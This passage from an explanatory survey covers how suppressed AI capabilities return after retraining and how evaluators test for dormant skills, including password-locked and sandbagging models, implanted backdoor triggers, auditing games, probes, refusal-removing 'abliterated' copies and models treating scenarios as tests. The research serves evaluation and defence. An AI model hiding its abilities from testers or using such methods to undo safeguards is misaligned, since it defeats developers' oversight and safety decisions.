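The researchers next measured how much training a model needed to acquire the capability, as a percentage of what a model with random weights needed. For the chess models late in training, the figure was at most 0.10% to 0.78%, depending on the run. The range was 3.1% to 7.5% when they included a 50-step warm-up, which restores the training algorithm's internal settings and contains none of the withheld signal. The lower range is therefore more relevant to an attacker who has little dangerous text,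 while the higher range is a better guide to the total amount of training.

The resources required depended on how far a fully trained model at the same stage had passed the target level. Marosi and Antal measured this distance in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, so one extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each extra logit reduced the resources required about tenfold in chess and ordinary text, and about fourfold in molecules.

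In chess, the target was a 60% probability of a legal move. When a fully trained model had only just reached 60%, a model without the signal needed about 30% as much training as a randomly initialized model to reach the target. That share should fall to about 3% when the fully trained model reaches 80%, which is one logit higher, and to about 0.3% when it reaches 92%.

The researchers repeated their scrambled-label test with country capitals. In the 7-billion-weight model, learning a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as much data as learning the real one. When training started from random weights, it took only 1.3 times as much. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from what the model had already learned about real countries and their capitals.

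### A programming language at 7 billion weights

The most realistic test tried to remove a whole subject, the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal filtered out 97% of the text about it and trained a 7-billion-weight model on the rest. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text at the same stage. They then continued training the filtered-data model on unfiltered text. The table compares how much text each model had been trained on when it reached the same accuracy.

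| Share of the gap closed | Text read after filtering stopped, as % of the unfiltered model's total | Rust read in total, as % of the unfiltered model's |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.1 | 28 |
| Three quarters | 3.4 | 13 |
| Nine tenths | 13 | 18 |

The middle column leaves out the 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter had let through, which makes the filter look almost useless. With those included, the filtered model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when it closed half the gap. That is still a large reduction, but far less than fiftyfold.

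The filtered model also became better at writing Rust. At first, 18% of its programs compiled, meaning that a computer could translate them into a working form, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 500 million more tokens of ordinary text, the rates were 37% for the filtered model and 41% for the unfiltered one. But the experiment was a single run, and both models had read only about 4 billion tokens by the time filtering stopped, which is very little for their size. In smaller models, the share of the data needed to recover a filtered subject showed no clear trend with size, so the steep fall in effort seen in chess may not apply equally to whole subjects.

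### Why some filters look more durable

Marosi and Antal point out that O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 300 million tokens, only 0.055% as many as the models were pretrained on. It took just under 0.2% to undo Rathi and Radford's filter, which would be about 1.1 billion tokens for the models O'Brien and colleagues attacked. O'Brien and colleagues may therefore have stopped before the knowledge had time to return.

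The size of the attack probably isn't the whole explanation. The Rust model was further trained on 500 million tokens, equal to 13% of its earlier training, but only about one token in 450 was Rust. Those roughly 1.1 million Rust tokens equal 0.03% of its earlier training, a smaller share than the biothreat papers in the failed attack.

The kind of capability probably matters too. Rust resembles other programming languages that stayed in the data, whereas many biology questions depend on separate facts, each of which a model needs to see at least once. O'Brien and colleagues also removed a good deal of related biology along with the most dangerous material. In chess, withholding the signal for related king-safety positions reduced the help a model got from the rest of its data by 63%, about twice the reduction from withholding it for the larger of two random sets of positions. The Rust model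 also relearned at its pretraining learning rate, which was about 13 times the rate in the biology attack. Neither the Rust study nor the biology study varied these factors separately.

Keeping a model from learning a skill worked better than removing the skill later. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had unlearned, through gradient ascent, how to respond to check, and trained them only on positions without check. Within 12 steps, the models' probability of choosing a legal escape over an unsafe move had returned to between 81% and 91%. Models that had never received the training signal for responding to check barely changed. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' results from fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia.

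Small leaks reduce the advantage. Chess models that had kept 3% of the signal later needed a quarter as much training as models that had kept none. Rathi and Radford likewise found that a few more labelling errors made an accurate filter noticeably worse. Delaying filtering until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who wants lasting protection therefore has to decide before training begins what to withhold, and then filter out almost all of it.

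### Training a fresh copy of an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get the benefits of filtering after a model already exists. They began with a test of whether perfect behaviour is enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. The measure of disagreement was

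D = sum over tokens of P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

where P is the probability from the model being copied and Q is the copying model's. D is zero only when the two agree completely. Training brought it close to zero, so from the outside the bilingual model looked as if it had never learned Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one picked it up much faster.

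The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models behaved almost identically before the attack, but only the one that had started with circuits for Korean recovered the language quickly. Copying outputs transfers the teacher's predictions but not its unused circuits. A new student has to develop its own circuits, and training doesn't push it to develop any for an ability the teacher never shows.

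In practice, a developer has no perfectly filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability in the usual way and had a fresh student model copy the result. The students were much harder to retrain than the unlearned models, and in some cases nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from using RMU to remove multiplication and division. The teacher still got 6.8% of those problems right, so the student could copy some of the unwanted skill. The teacher also got only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right, so the student couldn't learn from it to do them well.

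Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces its weights with random ones. Values in between keep part of the original model, and training it to copy the unlearned model's outputs then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, this method was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

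One of the researchers has since become more pessimistic, concluding that lasting unlearning may be impossible without a lot of computation. On this view, a network spreads each capability across weights that also support many others, so removing one means rebuilding much of the network, which takes more computation the more there is to rebuild. Damaging the network makes real removal possible but does not guarantee it, so a developer still has to test the result by retraining it. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and the same researcher suggests that if they unlearned first, they would get much of the protection for little extra cost.

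The evidence for this comes mostly from very small models (100 million weights in the language experiments), and Korean is easier to separate from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary biology. Even at best, the result is a model that resembles a filtered one, and the chess experiments showed that such a model can still learn the missing skill quickly.

### Compartments that a developer can remove

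Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A company that wants to give vetted virologists a model with virology knowledge, and everyone else a model without it, has to train two. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that produces both from one training run. The researchers developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

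GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network, alongside a large core that is always on:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the model uses the core and the virology module together. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mainly in the module, and deleting the module removes most of it. On general text, a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core works well with or without it.

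The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It compared five of the 16 possible combinations of modules, four with one module on and one with none. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and general performance hardly changed. Filtering would have needed five training runs to produce the same five versions.

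GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data. An ordinary model would need 60% of its training to predict text on the removed subjects as well as the GRAM model did, and 85% to match the filtered model. A filter treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module has already begun to specialise, and much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology seems to end up there.

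Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that its protections were relatively harder to bypass in larger models. That result needs some caution because the simulated attacker always had about 500,000 tokens, which is a smaller share of the training text as models and their training sets grow. For the 800-million-weight models it was about 0.003%, so the attack was far weaker than the one that undid Rathi and Radford's filter. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that an attacker with much more data should expect to recover some of the capability.

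The GRAM experiments also measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not test whether later training would blur the separation between the core and its modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. A company that keeps the modules for trusted customers would still have the full set of weights, which someone could steal. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the modules before release.

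### Edits designed to survive retraining

All of these methods require the developer to retrain a model or plan ahead. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, instead try to make ordinary unlearning more precise. They argue that it fails because it damages general mechanisms that harmful and harmless facts share. An attacker's training data rely on the same mechanisms, so retraining repairs them and the forgotten facts return. In one example, a change that made a model less likely to name Paris as the capital of France also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", with 84% of the effect it had on the Paris fact.

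CIR removes the shared part before it changes any weights. It finds the directions that appear most often in the model's internal activity and subtracts them:

specific part = a − sum over common directions of (a · d) × d

Here a is the internal activity for one piece of text, and each d is a common direction of length 1. If a is (3, 4) and the only common direction is (1, 0), the specific part is (0, 4). CIR does the same to the error signals that guide training and calculates the weight changes from what remains.

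Sondej and Yang tested CIR on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, following Deeb and Roger in asking about facts that the attacker had not used for retraining. On biology questions, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best rival method did. The ratio is this high largely because the rival had so little effect. No method can lower accuracy by more than 100 percentage points, so the rival lowered it by at most 1.25. With a version of CIR that had no training to protect other knowledge, accuracy after the attack was still 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, well above guessing.

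CIR takes less than three seconds of one chip's time per fact, and it increased the model's error on ordinary text by only 0.1%. But the test covered a few hundred questions, and the researchers expect that real protection would require unlearning vastly more facts. They also did not compare the edited model with one that had never learned the material, so their results don't show how close CIR came to erasing it.

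Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attacks by simulating them during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method that starts with a model that already has some safeguard. The developer simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version does badly on harmful material. After repeated rounds, fine-tuning should do little to improve the model's performance on that material.

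Later tests weakened the case for the method. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it, citing two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), attacks against it succeeded between 9% and 62% of the time, depending on the test, although it was more resistant than another defence, SEAM. A likely reason is that the training can prepare a model only for the kinds of attack it simulates, and an attacker can use a different kind.

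### Knowledge from outside the model, and the skills lost

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can use information it hasn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with a language model's help, and their filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the passages, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a person could find the information by searching. That is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where much of a model's value lies in explaining and connecting what it finds. Another advantage of filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, is that a model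 without the background has to reason at length about a dangerous request, which gives a company's monitoring systems more chances to detect it. This helps only if the company runs the model itself.

A developer also has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced their models' scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. A narrow filter like this preserves more useful knowledge than a broad one, but the chess results suggest that a model can learn much of a narrow skill from related material. Removing that material too should make the skill harder to regain, but in virology it would also remove knowledge that people need to make vaccines.

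A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from the low cost of restoring a withheld skill. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and training a second version on the missing material for approved users, which would cost far less than building another model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose leaving the weights unchanged and giving trusted users' models access to a restricted database. If the weights are open, anyone who has the missing text can restore the skill too.

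## How to test for dormant capabilities and what to monitor

A model can get the same low score whether a capability was suppressed, is being withheld or was never close to being learned. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to change the prompt, train the model a little or examine its internals. The table lists six tests that do this. Better prompting needs only ordinary access to the model, and ranking needs the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The other four need access to train the model or read its internals.

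| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What a positive result shows | What a negative result may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompting | Reworded requests, worked examples, more attempts | The best score reached | Users can reach the skill | The skill is absent, or nobody has found the right prompt |
| Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations | One to a few hundred correct answers | The score on new questions | The skill is within easy reach, whether dormant or nearly learned | The skill is absent, or the demonstrations were poor or off-topic |
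| Learning speed against a control skill | Training data for the restricted skill and for an equally hard new one | The ratio of examples needed | The model has a head start specific to the skill | There is no head start, or the suppression slows relearning |
| Ranking full answers | Questions with several possible answers, without letters | How often the right answer is the most likely | The model still favours right answers | The skill is absent, or the suppression affects the answer text too |
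| Probes | Internal states with known labels | The probe's accuracy | The information is there, though the model may not use it | The information is absent, or the probe was too simple or in the wrong place |
| Comparing versions | Weights or internal activity before and after training | The main differences | Training changed something related to the skill | Nothing relevant changed, or the skill was dormant in both versions |

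In every row, a negative result has at least one explanation other than a missing skill.

### The limits of prompting

A prompt can produce a false positive by supplying the skill itself. Greenblatt and Roger count a model as having a capability only if a "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary.

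False negatives are harder to rule out, because nobody can try every prompt. A model's own account of its abilities isn't conclusive either. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises experiments in which Claude models sometimes claimed they couldn't do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform.

### Skills locked behind a password

Greenblatt and Roger built password-locked models to find out when fine-tuning brings out a skill that prompting misses. Few natural examples of such hidden skills exist, and in those nobody knows how well the model could do at its best. With a locked model, the researchers could measure its full ability by entering the password.

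To lock a skill, the researchers fine-tuned an able model to give a strong model's answer when the password appeared before and after a question, and a much weaker model's answer when there was no password. For instance, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to write code like Pythia-1B unless it received the password. They did the same for solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. They then tried to unlock each model without the password, training it on one set of new problems and testing it on another.

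On the tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU it took a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

After 512 demonstrations from one area of maths, the models did as well in the other areas as if the demonstrations had covered all of them. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked others even when each subject had its own password, although the results varied on MMLU. Greenblatt and Roger suggest this is because correct answers in general remain a more prominent pattern for the model than correct answers in, say, biology. But the separate locks also worked less well, so these models did better without the password even before any demonstrations, which makes the result a little less impressive.

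The method failed, wholly or partly, in several cases. Training on subjects that the locking data had left out was not very effective. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below their performance with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this limit of weaker demonstrations weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for hazardous capabilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

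An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of the best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the locked skill in programming and critiques. It worked less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating one that rarely solved a problem, so there were few correct attempts to reward. A model locked into producing random tokens did not improve.

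A lock that fine-tuning adds to a finished model might be unusually shallow, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. To check, Greenblatt and Roger trained tiny models with 18 million weights on locked data from the start. The task was to apply a chain of simple functions, half of which did nothing without the password. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later, but still only a small amount.

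Naturally dormant skills may be harder to bring out than password-locked ones. The researchers had trained the strong models further on most of the tasks before locking them, which may have made the skills easier to recover. A password is also a very simple condition, whereas a naturally dormant skill might stay hidden for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways.

### When the evaluators do not know what to look for

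*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who, unlike Greenblatt and Roger, did not know which skills had been locked. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which ones were underperforming. Two were versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights that did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages.

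That team spent 160 person-hours reading outputs, trying prompts and using probes, and classified one of five models correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Training was much better at restoring performance than at detecting underperformance. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question restored every underperforming model to full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The rules allowed a harmless model to score up to five percentage points below the model it came from, so some of those improvements may also have been lost performance returning.

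Training on demonstrations from tests where a model was not underperforming did not reveal the hidden skill. This fits Greenblatt and Roger's result for subjects outside the lock. An evaluator therefore has to suspect the right skill before training can reveal it.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the kind of task they are about to measure. A release decision can then rely on the higher score, even if nobody knows why the model scored low before fine-tuning. Their models had a fixed rule trained into them and did not adapt to resist the fine-tuning, but a model that underperformed on purpose might.

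### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

When a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. With a password-locked model, evaluators can tell which by using the password to see what the model could already do. Other models have no such password, so evaluators need controls.

One control is to fine-tune on demonstrations that lack the skill. Greenblatt and Roger fine-tuned their locked models on answers from the same weak model they were already imitating, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, so they can hardly have taught the skill. Deeb and Roger's method provides a similar control for factual knowledge, because training a model on some facts can't teach it other facts that are independent of them.

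That method does not work for skills, which need a different control. Much as Marosi and Antal did with scrambled labels, the evaluator can train one copy of the model on the restricted skill and another on a control skill that is equally hard and that the model cannot have learned:

head start = N(control) / N(restricted)

N is the number of examples the model needs to reach the same score on new questions. If the restricted skill is answering questions about a dangerous area of biology, the control might use findings from the same field that appeared after the model's training data ended. In an invented example, if the model needs 600 examples for the control and 50 for the restricted skill, the head start is 600/50, or 12.

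The test's weakest assumption is that the two skills are equally hard to learn. New findings may be harder to learn because they are more surprising than old ones. The evaluator can check this by running both tests on a model that has learned neither skill, such as a smaller one trained on filtered data. Its ratio should be about 1. If it is 3, the new findings are three times as hard for that model, and correcting for this reduces the first model's head start from 12 to about 4.

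Even with a well-matched control, a head start may come from related training, as it did in Marosi and Antal's chess models. A low ratio can also mislead, because retraining may first have to undo the suppression, as in Luo and colleagues' grammar model.

### Reading answers without training the model

Ranking and probing involve no further training of the model, so they cannot teach it the skill. They have problems of their own.

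The ranking test, which Shone and Dunlap used to find surviving answers in unlearned models, is sensitive to answer length. A model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A four-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 gets 0.0625 and ranks below a one-token answer with a probability of 0.1. Averaging over the tokens corrects for this but can favour long answers that end predictably. It is safer to compare the rankings with those of an equally able model that never learned the subject, if one exists.

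Ranking also measures whether a model recognises an answer, which is easier than writing one, so a model that ranks the right answer first may still be unable to give useful instructions. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal activity in a chosen direction. They found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers.

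In the auditing game, probes for deception correctly identified one underperforming model on many tests, but a harmless habit such as using double negatives could also trigger them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews later work and notes that such probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

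A probe can also detect a signal that doesn't control the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues derived a direction from questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for sleeper agents, but steering a model along it worked no better than steering in random directions. At a minimum, an evaluator should run the same probe on a model that lacks the skill, and train another probe on shuffled labels, to see how accurate a probe can be when there is nothing to find.

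### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers usually have a copy of a model from before its latest training, which they can compare with the new version. Anthropic likens this to the "diff" tools programmers use to find the 50 lines that changed in a million lines of code. But ordinary fine-tuning can slightly change almost every weight in a neural network, so researchers look for differences in what the weights do.

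Comparing a model's overall internal activity before and after training can miss substantial changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Gemma model with 1 billion weights on four tasks. Chopra then compared the models' internal activity before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.96, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But when Chopra split the same activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, the similarity fell as low as 0.557.

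The lower figure may exaggerate the change. Each feature switches on only above a threshold, so a tiny shift can turn one on or off. The autoencoder was also trained on the original model and may fit the new one less well. In a preliminary study, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the autoencoder and tracked how its features changed. Still, an evaluator who checked only the overall similarity could approve a model in which a suppressed feature had returned.

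Comparing a model before and after finetuning is easier when the training data were narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, and that simple tools can reveal what the data were about. Training on a broad mixture would presumably leave fainter traces.

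### Auditing a model through its neurons

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether comparing neurons could help an auditor find behaviour that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. As in their work on unlearning, they compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A tool called the J-lens shows which words a neuron makes more likely. The method works partly because fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons whose functions were set in pretraining, so an auditor can interpret a new behaviour through neurons with familiar meanings.

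According to 凤凰网, the test used 68 adapters, most of them from public sources, of which 58 carried a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. One group produced hints about a secret word but never output the word itself, even when someone guessed it correctly. Another model mentioned Israeli food only once the date reached 2027.

The auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was given no information about how the models had been trained. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, making 174 audits per set.

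| What the auditor could use | Correct audits (%) |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40 |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61 |
| All of this, plus neuron readings | 75 |

The Israeli food behaviour never appeared in the outputs because none of the audit prompts mentioned 2027. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

More of the improvement came from the directions of change (21 percentage points) than from the neurons (14), so having the original model for comparison was already a large advantage. The percentages cover only models with something hidden, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean model, which is where the human team in the auditing game did badly. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the audits using a description of each model's training, and no such answer key exists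 for a model in real use.

The method has another limit when used to find dormant capabilities, because it looks for what changed between two versions of a model. It may reveal that fine-tuning suppressed a skill, but a skill that has been dormant since pretraining looks the same in both versions. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a common set of 56 models for comparing such methods, but it too is limited to behaviours that someone implanted on purpose.

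### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to one version of a model in one setting, so developers need to know which changes could make it out of date. Fine-tuning is the clearest case. A model needs retesting even after fine-tuning on harmless data, because training on unrelated material has weakened safeguards in several experiments. Merging adapters and compressing a model by rounding its weights can also make a result out of date, although neither involves training and an engineer might not think of them as updates. Developers should test the version that users will receive, after any merging and rounding.

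A new tool can extend what a model does without changing its weights. A search engine, for example, could supply facts that a developer filtered out of the training data. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning tests do not measure what a model gains from tools or from software that lets it work as an agent.

New groups of users bring new kinds of prompts. If a company launches its product in another country, people will write to it in a language that the safety tests may not have covered. How users describe themselves can matter too. Greenblatt and Roger cite research in which some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated, so testers who present themselves that way could underestimate the quality of the answers other users will get.

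### Signals to look for between tests

One warning sign that can appear without a full retest is unusually fast learning. If a model learns a restricted skill much faster than comparable material during a customer's fine-tuning run, it probably already had some of that skill. The customer may not be interested in the skill, so the fine-tuning service has to measure it separately during the run.

Another is a fall, from one version to the next, in the number of examples a model needs to regain a restricted skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that three successive versions need 4,000, 2,500 and 600 examples to regain the skill, and 5,000, 3,200 and 2,800 to learn a control skill. From the first version to the second, both numbers fall by a little over a third, so the model has probably just become better at learning. From the second to the third, the number for the restricted skill falls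 by about three-quarters and the number for the control barely changes, which suggests that something has weakened the suppression. The restricted skill becomes easier to restore in both cases, so a developer should also set a minimum number of examples in advance and act if a version needs fewer.

Internal features linked to a suppressed skill may become active before the skill shows in the model's answers. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Activity alone is weak evidence, because a prompt that merely mentions the subject can cause it, so it is more informative to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. Chopra's results are a reason to recheck what the features respond to after each round of training.

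Finally, a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity into text. One language model describes the activity and another tries to reconstruct it from the description, so training favours descriptions that preserve information. When the researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a scenario as a test even though its output did not mention a test.

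Reading outputs may catch less in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings are reasons to monitor internal activity as well.

A developer can also compare how often a behaviour occurs in tests and in a sample of real conversations. The tests and conversations should match in topic and language, since otherwise a difference may only reflect what people asked.

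### Who can see what

No single organisation sees all of this. In the table, a hosting service is a company that runs or fine-tunes models for other people.

| What to watch | Developer | Hosting service | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, merging and compression | Its own, and customers' on its servers | Those it carries out | Only what others disclose |
| New tools | Those it supplies | Those it supplies | Only what others disclose |
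| New user groups | On its own service | On its own service | Only what others disclose |
| Fast learning of a restricted skill | Yes | In customers' training runs, if it tests for it | With permission to train the model |
| Falling recovery cost | Yes | If it can train each version | With permission to train each version |
| Suppressed features becoming active | Yes | If it holds the weights and knows which features matter | With access to the internals |
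| Differences between tests and live use | On its own service | The live behaviour, but often not the test records | Its own tests, but usually not the live behaviour |

Outside evaluators depend on what the developer gives them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since described greater access for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms. A reviewer who has only a report can check the developer's reasoning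 but cannot run any of the six tests.

Anyone with a private copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, merge it with other models, round its weights, connect it to tools and share it with new users without anyone else knowing. Some altered copies are public. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the internal direction behind refusals. Some have been downloaded millions of times. Anyone with enough computing power can test these copies, but the count includes only those that people chose to share and label. The developer's last reliable chance to test is before release, and those tests should include the changes that downloaders are likely to make.

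### A worked retest rule

Fully testing every version of a model would be slow, so a company could run a quick check after each change and do a full retest only when the result crosses a threshold.

After each change, the company fine-tunes one copy of the model on 50 examples of a restricted skill and another copy on 50 examples of a matched control skill. It then compares the two gains in accuracy on new questions. If the restricted skill gains at least 15 percentage points more than the control, the company retests the model fully. For example, if the restricted skill rises from 26% to 48% and the control from 25% to 31%, the gains are 22 and 6 points. The difference is 16 points, which triggers a full retest.

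Suppose the skill has really become easier to restore in 2% of versions. The check catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(real | alarm) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, b is the base rate and f is the false-alarm rate. This comes to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. Out of 1,000 versions, 20 have the problem. The check catches 18 of them, misses 2 and raises 49 false alarms. An alarm is therefore a good reason to run a full retest but a poor reason to withdraw the model immediately.

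Raising the threshold to 25 points might cut false alarms to 1% and detection to 70%. The company would then run about 24 full retests instead of 67, but it would miss 6 problems instead of 2. Keeping the lower threshold would mean running about 43 more retests to find 4 more problems, or about 11 retests for each. This is worthwhile if missing a problem would be worse than running those 11 retests.

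The base rate also depends on how the model was changed. When customers fine-tune on material close to the restricted subject, the skill might return in 20% of versions. About 82% of the alarms would then be real at the original threshold. A company could reasonably hold those versions back until the retest is done and let other customers continue.

A company has to estimate both error rates from experiments. If it checks 20 versions that it knows to be harmless and gets one false alarm, its best estimate of the false alarm rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten test models were too few to estimate error rates. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because the company would have to restore the skill deliberately in test models, and a skill that returns by accident may behave differently.

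## What current rules ask for and where dormant capabilities escape them

Most rules for advanced AI rely on tests that a developer runs before releasing a model. The developer measures what the model can do, judges how dangerous that is and chooses safeguards to match. According to *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), this approach assumes that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. If so, a test result should stay valid until someone trains a new model.

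Dormant capabilities break the assumption that a model's measured abilities stay stable, because those abilities can change a great deal after very little training, or none. Das and Roy's unlearned model regained most of its lost biology score after 25 steps of retraining. The earlier score was accurate when measured, but anyone relying on it after retraining would have badly underestimated the model. Rules therefore have to specify how hard a developer must look for hidden abilities, which later changes require new tests, and who runs those tests when someone other than the developer makes the change.

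### Testing before release in the EU

The European Union's rules are the most detailed. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations) falls into this class by default. The provider can contest this classification, but not by citing its safeguards. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing. This approach is sound because suppressing a dangerous ability leaves it in the weights.

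Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate a model. An appendix to the safety chapter (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) gives the details and lists fine-tuning among the techniques. The developer's elicitation must at least match what likely misusers could achieve. The developer must also try to prevent the model from deceiving its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

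This standard covers much of what the suppression experiments revealed. If a likely attacker could retrain an unlearned model on a few hundred examples, the developer has to try that too, so a low score from prompting alone is not enough. Testers should have suitable access, which may include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks.

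Published tests do not always go that far. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with the appendix. One entry describes flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests. Both measures give a model more chances to succeed, but neither is likely to bring out an ability as well hidden as those in Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models.

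Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, abilities that improve later, and safeguards that someone bypasses. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer could express it as an amount of training, for instance by testing the model after ten times as much fine-tuning as it expects an attacker to manage.

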